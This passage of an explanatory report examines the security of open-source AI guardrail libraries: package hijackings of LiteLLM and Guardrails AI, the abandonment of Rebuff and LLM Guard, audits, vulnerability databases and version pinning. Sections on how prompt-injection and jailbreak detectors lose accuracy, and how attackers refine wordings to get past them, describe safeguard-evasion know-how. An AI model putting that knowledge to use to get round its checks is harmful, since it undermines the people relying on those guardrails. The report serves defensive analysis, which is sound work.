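Supporters of company-funded maintenance could point out that LiteLLM had fixed the weakness behind the first attack. In March, the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI with a stolen token. LiteLLM then switched to short-lived tokens. This improved security but left other routes open, and the October attacker had to take over the pipeline itself.

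More money would not obviously have closed these gaps. Staff had already listed one key for cancellation, which would have taken minutes, but LiteLLM did not check that anyone had done it. Giving the experimental platform a less powerful token would also have cost little.

Some of the risk came from running a business. The master key belonged to a new product the company was trying out, and the company relaxed the approval rule to publish faster. LiteLLM numbers its regular releases by the week, and it went from 1.83 to 1.107 between the two attacks. Its August summary lists 375 bug fixes and 142 changes that added features. Customers want new features and quick fixes, but every new tool needs credentials, and every extra release is another chance for a check to fail. The company therefore has more to guard than a volunteer who publishes twice a year.

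Attackers also compromise packages from larger companies. In the May campaign, they released a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral AI, one of Europe's best-funded AI developers. But a developer can't use these cases to judge how much safer or riskier a company's package is than a volunteer's, because attackers prefer packages with many users, and companies tend to build businesses around the same packages. Companies also publish longer accounts of what went wrong, so their failures are easier to study.

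Paying customers did somewhat better in October, when LiteLLM's free packages and images were affected but its private enterprise release, according to the company, was not. This fits the view that a contract protects users more than a company's name on a free library does. On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry with early fixes for the most severe flaws, arguing that attackers with AI agents can work out a flaw from a public patch before most users have upgraded. Anyone without access to the registry will have to wait for those fixes, a small version of the two-tier open source that Futurum Group warned about.

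### Doubt about the checks themselves

After ordinary credential theft, a company can replace the stolen keys, rebuild the machine and be fairly confident that the thief has lost access. If the hijacked package was a guardrail, the company must also find out whether the checks worked while the bad version was running. An online shop that used Guardrails AI 0.10.1 to screen its refund agent would have to find out which refunds the agent issued that night and whether a working library would have stopped any.

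Gurucul compared 0.10.1 with the clean version before it and found that only one file differed, so the published package still contained the normal code for running checks. The attack's known purpose was to steal credentials, and no public account describes altered verdicts. But the comparison covers only the package as PyPI distributed it, and the malicious code could have changed other files on any machine where it ran.

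Testing the library afterwards helps only up to a point. The shop could send it a card number and check whether it still masks the digits, which is a reasonable test for a fixed pattern. But a classifier that looks for prompt injection already misses some attempts, so a few extra misses wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with it. Ordinary tests would also have missed the event-stream code in most programs that contained it.

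The advice in the vulnerability databases covers credentials and accounts, but not the decisions the library made in the meantime. The shop would have to compare its refunds with the payment provider's records, because logs on the compromised machine are no longer reliable. Logs can also contain secrets. Six days before the March hijacking, LiteLLM had dealt with a bug that could write users' API keys into its logs when a custom guardrail returned the whole request.

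The same doubt applies to LiteLLM when a company runs its guardrails through the gateway. Penligent, a security vendor, warns that an attacker who compromises such a gateway can reach both the credentials and the controls over the agents. If several applications share the compromised gateway, the company has to review what all of them did.

Even replacing a hijacked guardrail can leave agents unprotected. When PyPI quarantines a project, installers can't find it and its owner can't change it (PyPI, 2024). That stops the malicious version from spreading, but in May it also blocked the clean versions of Guardrails AI. The company told users to install 0.10.0 from GitHub in the meantime. A team that set up a new server during the quarantine and had not seen the notice could not have installed the library. It would have had to keep the agent switched off or run it without the checks.

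## What happens when a guardrail library is abandoned?

When an owner stops working on a guardrail library, the last version stays on the registry, and people can go on installing it for years. This has already happened to two of Protect AI's tools, Rebuff and LLM Guard. A hijacking, by contrast, ends when the registry removes the bad version and the owner publishes a clean one.

### How Rebuff and LLM Guard ended

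Protect AI acquired the open source project Rebuff in July 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source*, and released its last version, 0.1.1, on 20 January 2024. The release notes on SourceForge (2024) described it as a major release and announced further features. Twelve people had contributed code, according to ecosyste.ms' *protectai / rebuff*, but changes stopped on 7 August 2024.

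The repository then sat idle for nine months. *Rebuff*, Cankurt's review of the tool, reports that Protect AI archived the repository on 16 May 2025. This fits an ecosyste.ms record that still listed it as open the day before, with 33 unresolved issues.

Protect AI had by then moved its work on prompt injection to LLM Guard. The library's developers released nine versions between January and August 2024 and withdrew two of them, according to the release list on piwheels. The next and last version came nine months later, on 19 May 2025. Ben, whose company sells a competing product, says the project was archived on 9 July 2026. Cankurt also lists it as archived and adds that Protect AI has stopped maintaining its detection models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

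Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025 and made it part of Prisma AIRS, a paid service that did much the same job as the free library, LLM Guard. Ben describes LLM Guard's decline as the usual result of an acquisition and compares it with Helicone, another AI tool that stopped adding features after a sale. But LLM Guard's releases had already slowed in the autumn of 2024, so the sale can't fully explain the decline.

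Many people still used the library shortly before it was archived, and many of them were slow to update it. According to pepy.tech, 39% of downloads in the quarter to June 2026 were of versions older than 0.3.16, which had been available for about a year. These figures predate the archiving, so they don't show how many users have left since.

### Why a guardrail ages faster than other code

People keep trying to get past a guardrail after its developers stop maintaining it, so it can't be relied on to work for decades without changes, as code that sorts a list or converts a date can.

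Abandonment probably affects detection models most. LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner, for example, uses a classifier that Protect AI trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It recognises new attacks only if they resemble the ones in those examples. Attackers move away from wordings that fail and share the ones that work, so unless somebody collects the new attacks and retrains the model, a growing share of attacks will be unlike those it was trained on.

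When Laiyer AI released LLM Guard's first model for detecting prompt injections in late 2023, it complained in *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release* that there had been "no concerted effort" to update the open models for novel attacks. Protect AI later replaced that model with a second version, which it tested on more than 20,000 injections kept out of the training data. Nobody at the company is working on a third, so LLM Guard's users now also depend on a model that isn't being updated for new attacks.

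An installation of Rebuff could keep learning after the project ended, but only from attacks that had already succeeded, and its fixed rules stayed the same. An early version of Rebuff's project page describes how it hid a marker word in the developer's instructions to the model. If the word appeared in a reply, the instructions had leaked, and Rebuff stored the message that caused the leak so that it could recognise similar ones.

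An abandoned library's rules can also go out of date. A scanner for secrets typically recognises an access key by its format, such as a specific prefix followed by a set number of characters. Ben points out that when a provider introduces a new format, an older scanner doesn't detect those keys. An online shop's agent could then send a customer a working key. The shop's tests would still pass because the scanner would catch keys in the old formats.

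The library's dependencies also become riskier to use as researchers find flaws in them. LLM Guard relies on large packages such as torch and transformers, and its version limits can prevent users from installing the fixed releases. Since development of the original stopped, the maintainers of one fork have had to deal with a critical flaw in transformers and another that they fixed by updating part of Microsoft's Presidio.

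Some checks don't have these problems. Guardrails AI has validators that test whether text is valid JSON, a standard data format, or exactly two words long, and these will give the same answers in ten years. But Ben says most teams run only a few of LLM Guard's more than 35 scanners, usually those for personal data, secrets and prompt injection, and sometimes toxic language. The scanners for secrets and prompt injection are among those that most need updates.

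### Tests of old detectors

The best evidence that detectors lose accuracy over time comes from jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector they trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

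The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. If it detected a slightly altered jailbreak, the new wording went into its training data and helped it detect the next alteration. The detector then missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%, while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It needed no human labels after the first month. Upkeep can take fairly little work, but somebody has to do it. Piet and colleagues also warn that this kind of retraining fails when a completely new type of attack appears.

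These results may not carry over exactly to guardrails for agents. The study covered handwritten jailbreaks and assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector. If they did adapt, the decline would be worse. On the other hand, jailbreaking was new in 2023 and may have been changing unusually fast. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites the study as evidence of decline over time, and proposes a monitor that warns the operator when incoming attacks no longer look like the known ones.

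Malware detectors have a longer history, and their detection rates decline more slowly. In one test, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of malware and ran it on each later month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in the training data. In the last two months, it caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained monthly caught 99.5%.

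False alarms also increased. The researchers had set the detector to flag one harmless file in a thousand, but it flagged about four in a thousand in one month and about six in another. An old guardrail could likewise block more of a shop's genuine refund requests as customers change how they write, even if attackers try nothing new.

Some detectors remain accurate over time. *PP3D* (2025) describes one that uses images of web pages to find scams. It caught 97.8% of the scam pages in a later collection, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Scam pages may change less than prompts do because they still have to look convincing to a person.

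LLM Guard has been tested recently, but there is no record of a decline. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) ran its injection scanner on several sets of prompts. The hardest set mixed 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. When they adjusted the scanner to flag at most 5% of the harmless prompts, it caught only one attack (0.3%), while a simple method based on word counts caught more than half.

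That is a very poor result, but the scanner may have done just as badly on such prompts when it was new. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that Protect AI measured its second model on private test data that outsiders can't check, so there is no dependable earlier score for comparison.

Maintained detectors can also perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of 1,300 published test prompts, but only 34% of 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. Some of the published prompts may have been in its training data. Age is one reason to doubt a library's detector, but a recent release doesn't guarantee that the detector can handle new attacks.

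### A current check that uses Rebuff

A developer who replaces Rebuff could easily end up using it again. Cankurt recommends several maintained replacements, including Guardrails AI. In late November 2026, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 validators. The one whose name most obviously matches Rebuff's purpose, Detect Prompt Injection, "finds prompt injection using the Rebuff prompt library", according to its description.

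When Guardrails AI moved its validators to public packages in 2026, it published this check on PyPI with the same description rather than dropping or rebuilding it, even though Protect AI had archived Rebuff more than a year earlier. A developer who looks at the package sees a company's name and a recent product, and won't see the problem unless they know that Rebuff was archived.

It is unclear from the description whether the check installs the Rebuff package or only reuses its prompts. A list of the shop's dependencies would at least include Rebuff if the check installs the package, but it would not show prompts that Guardrails AI had copied into its own code.

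An abandoned guardrail can still improve if it relies on a language model that developers can upgrade. Rebuff prompts a second language model, which the developer can choose, to judge whether a message is an attack. Its registry page still lists gpt-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023, as the default. A developer who switched to a current model would probably catch some attacks that Rebuff's maintainers had never seen, although nobody is checking whether prompts written for an old model suit a new one.

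Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) describes a newer alternative, a validator that an outside developer contributed in October 2025. It uses another language model to score each message and fails any that scores above 0.8. The catalogue lists both checks without marking either as older, so a shop would have to read the descriptions and recognise Rebuff's name to know which is older. The people best placed to add a warning now work on other projects at Harvey.

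### Forks of LLM Guard

Abandonment needn't be final, because anyone may copy open source code and continue developing it. LLM Guard's licence allows this, and the project has 468 forks, or copies, on GitHub. But people also fork a project to suggest a single change or keep a personal copy, so the number of forks doesn't show that anyone has taken over the work.

One fork, LLM Guard Rails, is meant to replace the original. But when its maintainers published version 0.3.17, the installation instructions still gave the command for installing "llm-guard", which is Protect AI's package. Anyone who copied that command got the original library instead of the fork. Their program would have run normally, with no warning that it lacked the fork's fixes.

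The maintainers corrected the command in version 0.3.18. By then, LLM Guard Rails' list of changes included fixes for two security flaws in dependencies and three ordinary bugs, support for newer versions of Python, and a new scanner with more than ten built-in patterns for threats to agents. That is more maintenance than Protect AI's users are getting. But the list doesn't mention retraining any of the detection models, so the fork's injection scanner may be no better at detecting new attacks than the original.

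Updating a detection model takes different skills from fixing code. Somebody has to collect recent attacks, label them, train the model and check that it doesn't block too many harmless messages. Copying the old model into a new package is much easier. HikmaAI (2026) converted Protect AI's second injection model to a smaller and faster format and stated that "no retraining was performed". A developer who noticed only the date could mistake it for a detector trained in 2026.

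Users also have to decide whether to trust the new maintainers. LLM Guard Rails is hosted under a personal GitHub account, and its maintainers upload releases without PyPI's Trusted Publishing. Protect AI didn't use Trusted Publishing for LLM Guard's last release either, but users knew which company was responsible. There is no sign that anything is wrong with the fork, but a user who moves to it gives strangers access to their application, much as Dominic Tarr gave a stranger control of event-stream. The user probably also knows less about the fork's maintainers than Lasse Collin knew about Jia Tan.

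Another fork comes from the company Akto. DepScope's *akto-llm-guard* page shows 125 downloads a week in May 2026, when the original had about 500 times as many. That was before the original was archived, so users had less reason to switch, and Akto may have made the fork mainly for its own use. The fork's latest version was also numbered 0.3.17 and had the same description as Protect AI's library. Someone looking for the successor to LLM Guard 0.3.16 could find two packages numbered 0.3.17, from different people and with different contents.

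Forks can work well under better conditions. OpenBSD still uses LibreSSL, its fork of OpenSSL, more than twelve years after Heartbleed. LibreSSL's developers were experienced programmers who needed an encryption library for their own operating system, so they had a reason to maintain it even if no one else used it. A fork of LLM Guard would have better prospects if a company that relied on it every day assigned staff to maintain it.

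Ben doubts that many companies will. He recommends a private fork only for those that must run security tools from code they control and have people to maintain it indefinitely. Otherwise, he writes, a fork is "the archived repo with extra steps". The results of LLM Guard's forks so far somewhat support his view. The right to fork lets anyone continue the work and gives users time to find a replacement, but it doesn't provide the people or training data needed to keep the library going.

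### Abandonment compared with hijacking

Hijackings are easier to notice than abandonment. Outsiders reported both LiteLLM attacks and the one on Guardrails AI within about two hours, and vulnerability databases then listed the bad versions. When a library is abandoned, there is no such event to report. In May 2026, a year after LLM Guard's last release, its PyPI page still included the line "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". Rebuff's page carried no notice of the archiving in December 2026.

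An abandoned tool can also stay in use because other projects still publish instructions for it. In May 2026 the documentation of LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications, still explained how to install Rebuff. The example connected to a server that the Rebuff project ran, a method that Rebuff had replaced in its last release more than two years earlier. If that server is no longer running, an application that fails open would let every message through unchecked.

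Even attentive users can't always tell when a project has ended. LLM Guard went nine months without a release before publishing one in May 2025. By the following winter it had again gone months without a release, and this time the project had ended, but it wasn't archived until several months later. Ben therefore considers archiving "more honest than letting a repo rot silently". Meta's LlamaFirewall also had its last release in May 2025, but its users have had no such clear signal of whether it has ended.

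Abandonment lasts longer than a hijacking but does less damage at any one time. A hijacked version can steal every credential on a user's machine within hours. The frozen detector that Piet and colleagues tested still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months. A company that runs LLM Guard today is probably safer with it than with no check, and has time to plan a replacement before removing it.

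The problem gets worse if the shop does nothing. Users of a hijacked library can usually return to a clean version, but users of an abandoned one have to choose another product, connect it and repeat their testing. They may also never learn which attacks the old library missed. The use of a stolen key may eventually show up in a bill or access log, but an attack that a detector missed is logged as an ordinary message that passed.

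## What can audits, scans and certificates find?

A company could read a guardrail library's code before installing it, but most would rather rely on somebody else's check. They can look for an audit, a score, a badge, a clean scan, a signed build record or a compliance certificate. These cover very different things, so a library can have several and still be unsafe.

| Check | Who does it | Who usually pays | What it covers |
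|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | A security firm | A fund such as Alpha-Omega, or the library's owner | One version of the code |
| Automated score | A program | The organisation that runs the program | Visible habits, such as reviewing changes |
| Best practices badge | The project's own maintainers | Nobody; the maintainers give their time | The maintainers' answers about how they work |
| Flaw report | An outside researcher | Often nobody, sometimes a reward scheme | Whatever the researcher chose to examine |
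| AI search for flaws | AI companies, security firms or maintainers | Whoever runs the model | Mostly source code |
| Provenance attestation | The system that builds the package | Nobody separately; npm has it built in | Which pipeline built the package |
| Compliance certificate | An outside assessor | The company under assessment | The company's procedures |

### Code audits and behaviour tests

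In a code audit, security specialists read a program's source code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. They don't usually measure how many prompt injections a detector misses. That requires a behaviour test, which sends the guardrail many attacks and harmless messages and counts its errors.

A behaviour test and a code audit check different things, so a library can pass one and fail the other. The hijacked version of Guardrails AI still contained the normal code for its checks, so it would probably have passed a behaviour test while it stole credentials. LLM Guard's code may be sound, but its prompt injection scanner did very badly in a recent test.

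NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports a behaviour test of the company's own guardrail library. NVIDIA ran Garak, an open source tool that sends known attacks to a model, against a sample chatbot in four set-ups. The first had no protection and each later one added more, so developers can see how much each layer helps. But NVIDIA makes both Garak and the library, and it chose the sample chatbot. A company that uses different guardrails would have to repeat the test on its own configuration, as NVIDIA suggests.

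The security vendor Robust Intelligence (2023) tested NeMo Guardrails from outside. The guarded chatbot could behave very differently after each restart, and once it had left its assigned topic, the testers could lead it further off. Robust Intelligence concluded that the library needed more testing before companies used it in live products. These results are too old to be strong evidence about the current version, but the differences between restarts are a good reason to run any behaviour test more than once.

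A search in December 2026 found no published independent code audit of NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI or LLM Guard. One may still exist, since an owner could have paid for a private audit, or OSTIF's review of open source AI projects may have covered one of the three.

The nearest substitute is an automated scan of Guardrails AI, elfrost's *guardrails-ai/guardrails — security scan*. It produced 17 findings, 13 of them rated high. After reviewing them, elfrost kept three distinct problems and dismissed about four findings as false alarms. In the most serious problem, Guardrails AI set an upper limit on the LiteLLM versions it would accept, and seven published security advisories applied at that limit. An auditor who read only Guardrails AI's own code could easily have missed this, but a scanner can't judge whether a library's design makes sense.

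A paid audit would probably find more flaws, but not all of them. OpenSSL's 2023 audit, for example, missed old flaws that AISLE's AI later found. Auditors have limited time and often agree in advance to examine only certain parts of the code.

Audits also go out of date. An audit of NeMo Guardrails from April 2026 would not have covered the versions that NVIDIA released later that year. Likewise, a review of LiteLLM's procedures in April couldn't have found the key that its staff leaked in May.

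### Scores and badges

Scores cost far less than audits, so they can cover far more projects. Every week, the OpenSSF runs a free tool called Scorecard on the million open source projects it considers most critical, based on how many others depend on them directly. Scorecard gives each project marks from 0 to 10 for practices such as reviewing changes, pinning dependencies and having a security policy. Developers can use it to see quickly whether a project has been archived or has no way to report a flaw.

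The OpenSSF warns that the checks are rough and that "there are false positives and false negatives". It also discourages people from relying on the total score. In an example from its documentation, a test project scores 7.9 out of 10 overall despite scoring 1 for maintenance and 0 for its security policy. A developer worried about abandonment would learn more from the maintenance score than from the total. The weekly scan leaves out three checks, including the one on contributors, because they would take too many requests to GitHub.

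Other scores can be harder to interpret. Shortly before May 2026, DepScope gave Guardrails AI 25 out of 25 for security and listed no known vulnerabilities. It also gave the library 0 out of 20 for popularity, despite its many downloads. In May an attacker hijacked the library, and a separate flaw in its installer became public.

By June, Snyk was warning users about the hijacking and listed a high-severity flaw in every version of the library, but it still rated the library's maintenance "Healthy". It based this rating partly on a release within the past three months and at least one recent interaction on GitHub. Such a score can describe a project's recent activity fairly well, but users couldn't have predicted the sale to Harvey three months later from it.

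Maintainers assess their own projects for the OpenSSF's Best Practices Badge by answering questions on a public website, and a project earns the badge if the answers meet the criteria. According to OpenSSF's *aigis*, the owner of Aigis, the small guardrail project hosted under a personal account, opened its entry on 11 May 2026 and earned the badge less than eight hours later.

Aigis lost the badge on 16 May. Its entry then showed 66 of 67 criteria as met. The only visible problem was a missing web link in the answer about rules for contributors, so the software was presumably no more dangerous than before.

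Some of the answers that did count are weak. One criterion asks how quickly the project has responded to vulnerability reports in the past six months, but the answer cites a promise to acknowledge reports within 72 hours. Another answer is unintelligible because two sentences have run together. The site seems to check for a link more strictly than it checks an answer's content.

The entry is still useful because it gives outsiders specific claims to check. Aigis says it has 1,002 automated tests, and that a change fails if the tests cover less than 68% of the code. It also discloses having only one main developer. The test figures indicate how carefully the developer works but don't show how many real attacks the firewall would catch.

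The badge also requires projects to patch publicly known flaws of medium or higher severity within 60 days. The OpenSSF admits that this could leave users exposed to attackers worldwide for two months. Guardrails AI would have had trouble meeting even this fairly generous deadline in 2026.

### Five databases and one flaw

Guardrails AI's installer ran scripts from catalogue packages without checking them. Security databases list this flaw as CVE-2026-31233. A CVE number lets researchers, companies and scanning tools refer to the same flaw.

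OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) shows that the CVE number dates from 9 March and that the flaw became public on 12 May through MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the CVE system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) links to a write-up on the note-sharing site Notion. The database entries don't name who found the flaw or give the date Guardrails AI learned of it. Researchers often wait before publishing so that a project can prepare a fix, but it is unclear whether that happened here.

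The US government's database added little. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026) had no severity score of its own, and OpenCVE listed NVD's analysis as deferred.

The other databases differed on whether a fix existed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry from the Python advisory database, listed versions up to 0.6.7 as affected. Snyk's *guardrails-ai@0.9.3* listed every version, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-40120* (2026) implied that 0.6.8 was safe.

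| Database | Versions affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCVE | Up to 0.6.7 | None from the company |
| GitLab | Up to 0.6.7 | "No solution available yet" |
| OSV | Up to 0.6.7 | None listed |
| Snyk | All | None |
| Positive Technologies | Before 0.6.8 | Update to 0.6.8 or later |

The limit of 0.6.7 may simply be the version the finder tested. That version was already old, since Guardrails AI released 0.9.2 a week after the date on the CVE number. Positive Technologies may then have assumed that the next version was safe, but none of the other four databases supports that assumption.

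If a shop ran version 0.10.2 in June, a scanner using GitLab's data would probably have raised no alarm, while Snyk's would have raised one that no update could clear. The shop's developers would have had to read the installer's code to find out which was right. Open source makes that possible, but they were hoping the scanner would spare them that work.

Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* describes a move to PyPI that also retired the installation command, though the company may have made the change for reasons other than the flaw. If it closed the old catalogue on 6 August as planned, the command had nothing left to install, which probably ended the danger 86 days after the flaw became public. The badge's deadline would have been 11 July.

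An earlier flaw in Guardrails AI, which GitLab lists under 2024, allowed a malicious file to run code on a user's computer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026) gives 0.5.10 as the version with the fix, so users can learn from a scanner which version to install. A vulnerability report is much more useful when the maintainers confirm which version fixes the problem.

### What scanners and researchers miss

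Companies often rely on dependency scanners, which compare an application's packages with databases of known flaws and give no warning about flaws that aren't listed. *Four AI Stack Risks bundler-audit Won't Flag* (Bizzinotto, 2026) describes four recent problems related to AI features in Ruby applications, including an access token that ends up in debug logs and a malicious code editor extension. None had an advisory against a Ruby package, so a scanner would not have flagged them.

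Some scanners may miss a flaw at first, even if it has an advisory. In September 2026 the team behind Laravel, a framework for building websites, announced security fixes for two of its AI packages. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, noted that neither flaw had a CVE number yet, so scanners that depend on those numbers might miss them.

Attackers may exploit flaws before the databases are updated. Bizzinotto gives the example of four flaws that GitLab found in the Ruby language. Ruby's developers fixed them on 23 October, and six days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added one of them to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

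A database can list a flaw only after somebody finds it. Outside researchers do much of this work, and they tend to examine widely used software. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new flaws in LiteLLM that could affect millions of users, who were advised to update immediately. By then, an attacker had been using LiteLLM's leaked master key for four days. Updating would have fixed the flaws but would not have stopped the attacker from using the key.

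Reward schemes can draw researchers to a project, but some, including curl's, have had trouble with the number of reports. HackerOne has paused a programme that pays people for finding flaws in open source software, according to theluckystrike on *Security Research Ops*, a personal website about bug hunting. The reward for a critical flaw had reportedly fallen from $9,250 to $2,257 because researchers with AI tools were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. A personal website is weak evidence, but the explanation fits what Daniel Stenberg has described at curl.

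AI models can now find flaws that years of human review have missed, as AISLE's did in OpenSSL. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents a collaboration with OpenAI on previously unknown flaws. JFrog, which sells software for managing packages, argues that users should judge suppliers by how quickly they repair such flaws. That test seems reasonable because any large project is likely to have flaws that a model could find. Guardrails AI did badly on this test with the installer flaw, since several databases still listed no fix weeks after it became public.

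AI searches for ordinary mistakes have much the same limitation as human ones, because nobody can tell from source code who has stolen a password. Little public evidence exists on how well AI searches work on guardrail libraries. Supporters of open code can fairly say that anyone may now run such a search on a library they depend on. But Snyk's users knew about the installer flaw and still had no fixed version to install, which supports the case for paying for maintenance.

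### Valid signatures on malicious packages

While the scanners and researchers described so far mostly look for mistakes in code, provenance attestations help show whether a package came from the project it names. When a pipeline builds a package, it can attach a signed record of the source repository and the automated steps it used. Users or their installation tools can then compare the record with what they expected.

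Attestations could help in a case like LiteLLM's first hijacking, in which the attackers bypassed the company's pipeline. If LiteLLM had attached attestations to all its releases and users had required them, the malicious versions would have stood out because they had none.

Attestations didn't protect users of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. One of those packages normally had more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release pipeline, so the malicious versions came with valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and its usual release process.

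The attestations followed SLSA, a standard with several levels of protection. According to the standard's makers, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and a signed record (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 also requires the system to keep builds from affecting each other or accessing signing credentials. SLSA's account contradicts reports that the malicious packages met Level 3, including devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*, which called them the first documented malicious npm packages to do so.

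SLSA argues that a system that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. Its makers want to defend the standard, but their explanation is specific, and the attack did depend on weaknesses that Level 3 rules out. They also admit that no level would have corrected the unsafe setting that first let the attackers in. And they say a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy, since a build record can't show whether the source code was harmless.

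Level 2 still offers some protection against impostors, such as a copy of a guardrail library with a similar name. Whoever makes the copy can't produce a valid record that it came from the original project's repository, so the shop could use attestations to avoid it. The shop would need other protection against an attacker who controls the real project's pipeline.

The malicious TanStack packages would also have passed a stricter check in which users required the correct repository and release process. LiteLLM's users had the same problem in October, when LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed a malicious version.

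TanStack could have noticed the attack sooner by monitoring its releases. Both automated runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA calculates that an alert for packages from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and later admitted, "We need monitoring on our own publishes." According to devtake, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, and another security company, Socket, phoned the maintainers at around the same time.

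Independent rebuilding is another possible safeguard. Someone outside the project builds the package from the public source on separate machines, and users install that copy or compare it with the official one. An attacker inside the original pipeline wouldn't automatically control the second build. But the comparison works only if the same source always produces the same package. Rebuilding would also reproduce any malicious code already in the source.

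Few companies could check all these records for every dependency. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could do it and publish a single signed result. This would save a small company a lot of work, but the company would have to trust that organisation's judgement, much as customers trust the assessors who issue compliance certificates.

### Delve and LiteLLM's certificates

Companies that sell software often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside assessor describes how the seller protects data. The seller chooses and pays the assessor. A normal assessment takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, but a startup called Delve promised one in days. LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications before the malware attack, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again,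 with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post from March 2026, accused the company Delve of faking its clients' compliance. The post alleges that Delve invented evidence, wrote conclusions for assessors who approved them without proper checks, and told clients they had met every requirement when it had skipped major ones. An archived copy dates from 19 March, five days before the first LiteLLM hijacking.

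WeMoral, which takes the accuser's side, says 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical and shared a typing error. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal*. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reported.

A template could explain similar wording and a repeated error but not invented evidence, so the central question is whether anyone really examined the clients' systems. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considers the allegations specific enough to take seriously but has not verified them. WeMoral reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither event proves the accusations, and none of these accounts reports a ruling by a court or regulator.

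Accounts also differ about Lovable, an AI company. 1 Smart Business Story lists it among the clients leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reports Lovable's statement that it is not a customer. Both could be correct if Lovable had already left.

There is no evidence that Delve's work caused either attack on LiteLLM. The attackers used stolen credentials, and a certificate, genuine or fake, doesn't give anyone access to a release pipeline. The harm would be to customers who trusted LiteLLM more because of a certificate it hadn't properly earned.

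A real assessment might have helped, because an assessor who examines a company's procedures could have asked LiteLLM about its long-lived credentials and how it dealt with leaked keys. An auditor who reads only the library's code would have no reason to ask. But a certificate's value would still depend on the company continuing to follow the procedures assessed. LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases in the same week as the October hijacking, so by then even a certificate honestly earned that summer would have covered a safeguard no longer fully in place.

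## How far can users protect themselves?

A company that uses a guardrail library can choose which versions to install and how soon, and it can limit what the library can access while it runs, but it can't revoke a key that the library's owner has leaked. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Okta, which sells login management software, wrote that the damage to each organisation depended on whether it had pinned its versions and scanned new code for malware.

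### Exact versions and checksums

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. If an online shop doesn't specify a version of LiteLLM, the installer usually fetches the newest release each time the shop builds its application, so the shop may run code it hasn't tested. If the shop pins version 1.82.0, the installer won't fetch a malicious 1.82.7.

The shop also has to pin the packages its packages depend on. A lock file does this by listing every package in the application with its exact version and a checksum, a short code calculated from the package file's contents. If a downloaded file has a different checksum, the installer won't install it. PyPI warns that the popular command "pip freeze" doesn't make a proper lock file, because it records only names and versions.

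Checksums help most where someone can put new contents under an old name. Publishers label Docker images with tags, which they can move from one image to another. During the October hijacking, the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to a malicious image (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*), although a team could reasonably have thought "main-stable" was a careful choice. Attackers had used the same weakness in March, when they moved tags belonging to the scanner Trivy to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

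A checksum confirms only that a file hasn't changed. A team that created its lock file during the March attack would have recorded the malicious version and its checksum. After the attack, LiteLLM published checksums for the releases it had examined, so users could check their own files against that list.

### How many installs fetched the newest version

A search in December 2026 found no survey of how many developers pin their guardrail libraries or review their dependencies. The closest substitute is a calculation PyPI made after the March hijacking.

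LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so about 258,000 installs would be expected in the 152 minutes the malicious versions were available. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of those versions, about 46% of the expected total. It concluded that between 40% and 50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version each time. The low end of the weekly range gives 53% and the high end gives 39%, so the choice of rate doesn't change the estimate much.

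It is still an estimate about installs, which automated builds inflate. The remaining installs also weren't all the result of caution. Some probably came from projects that capped the version for reasons unrelated to security, or from old set-ups that nobody had touched for months. Download figures can't distinguish deliberate pins from forgotten ones.

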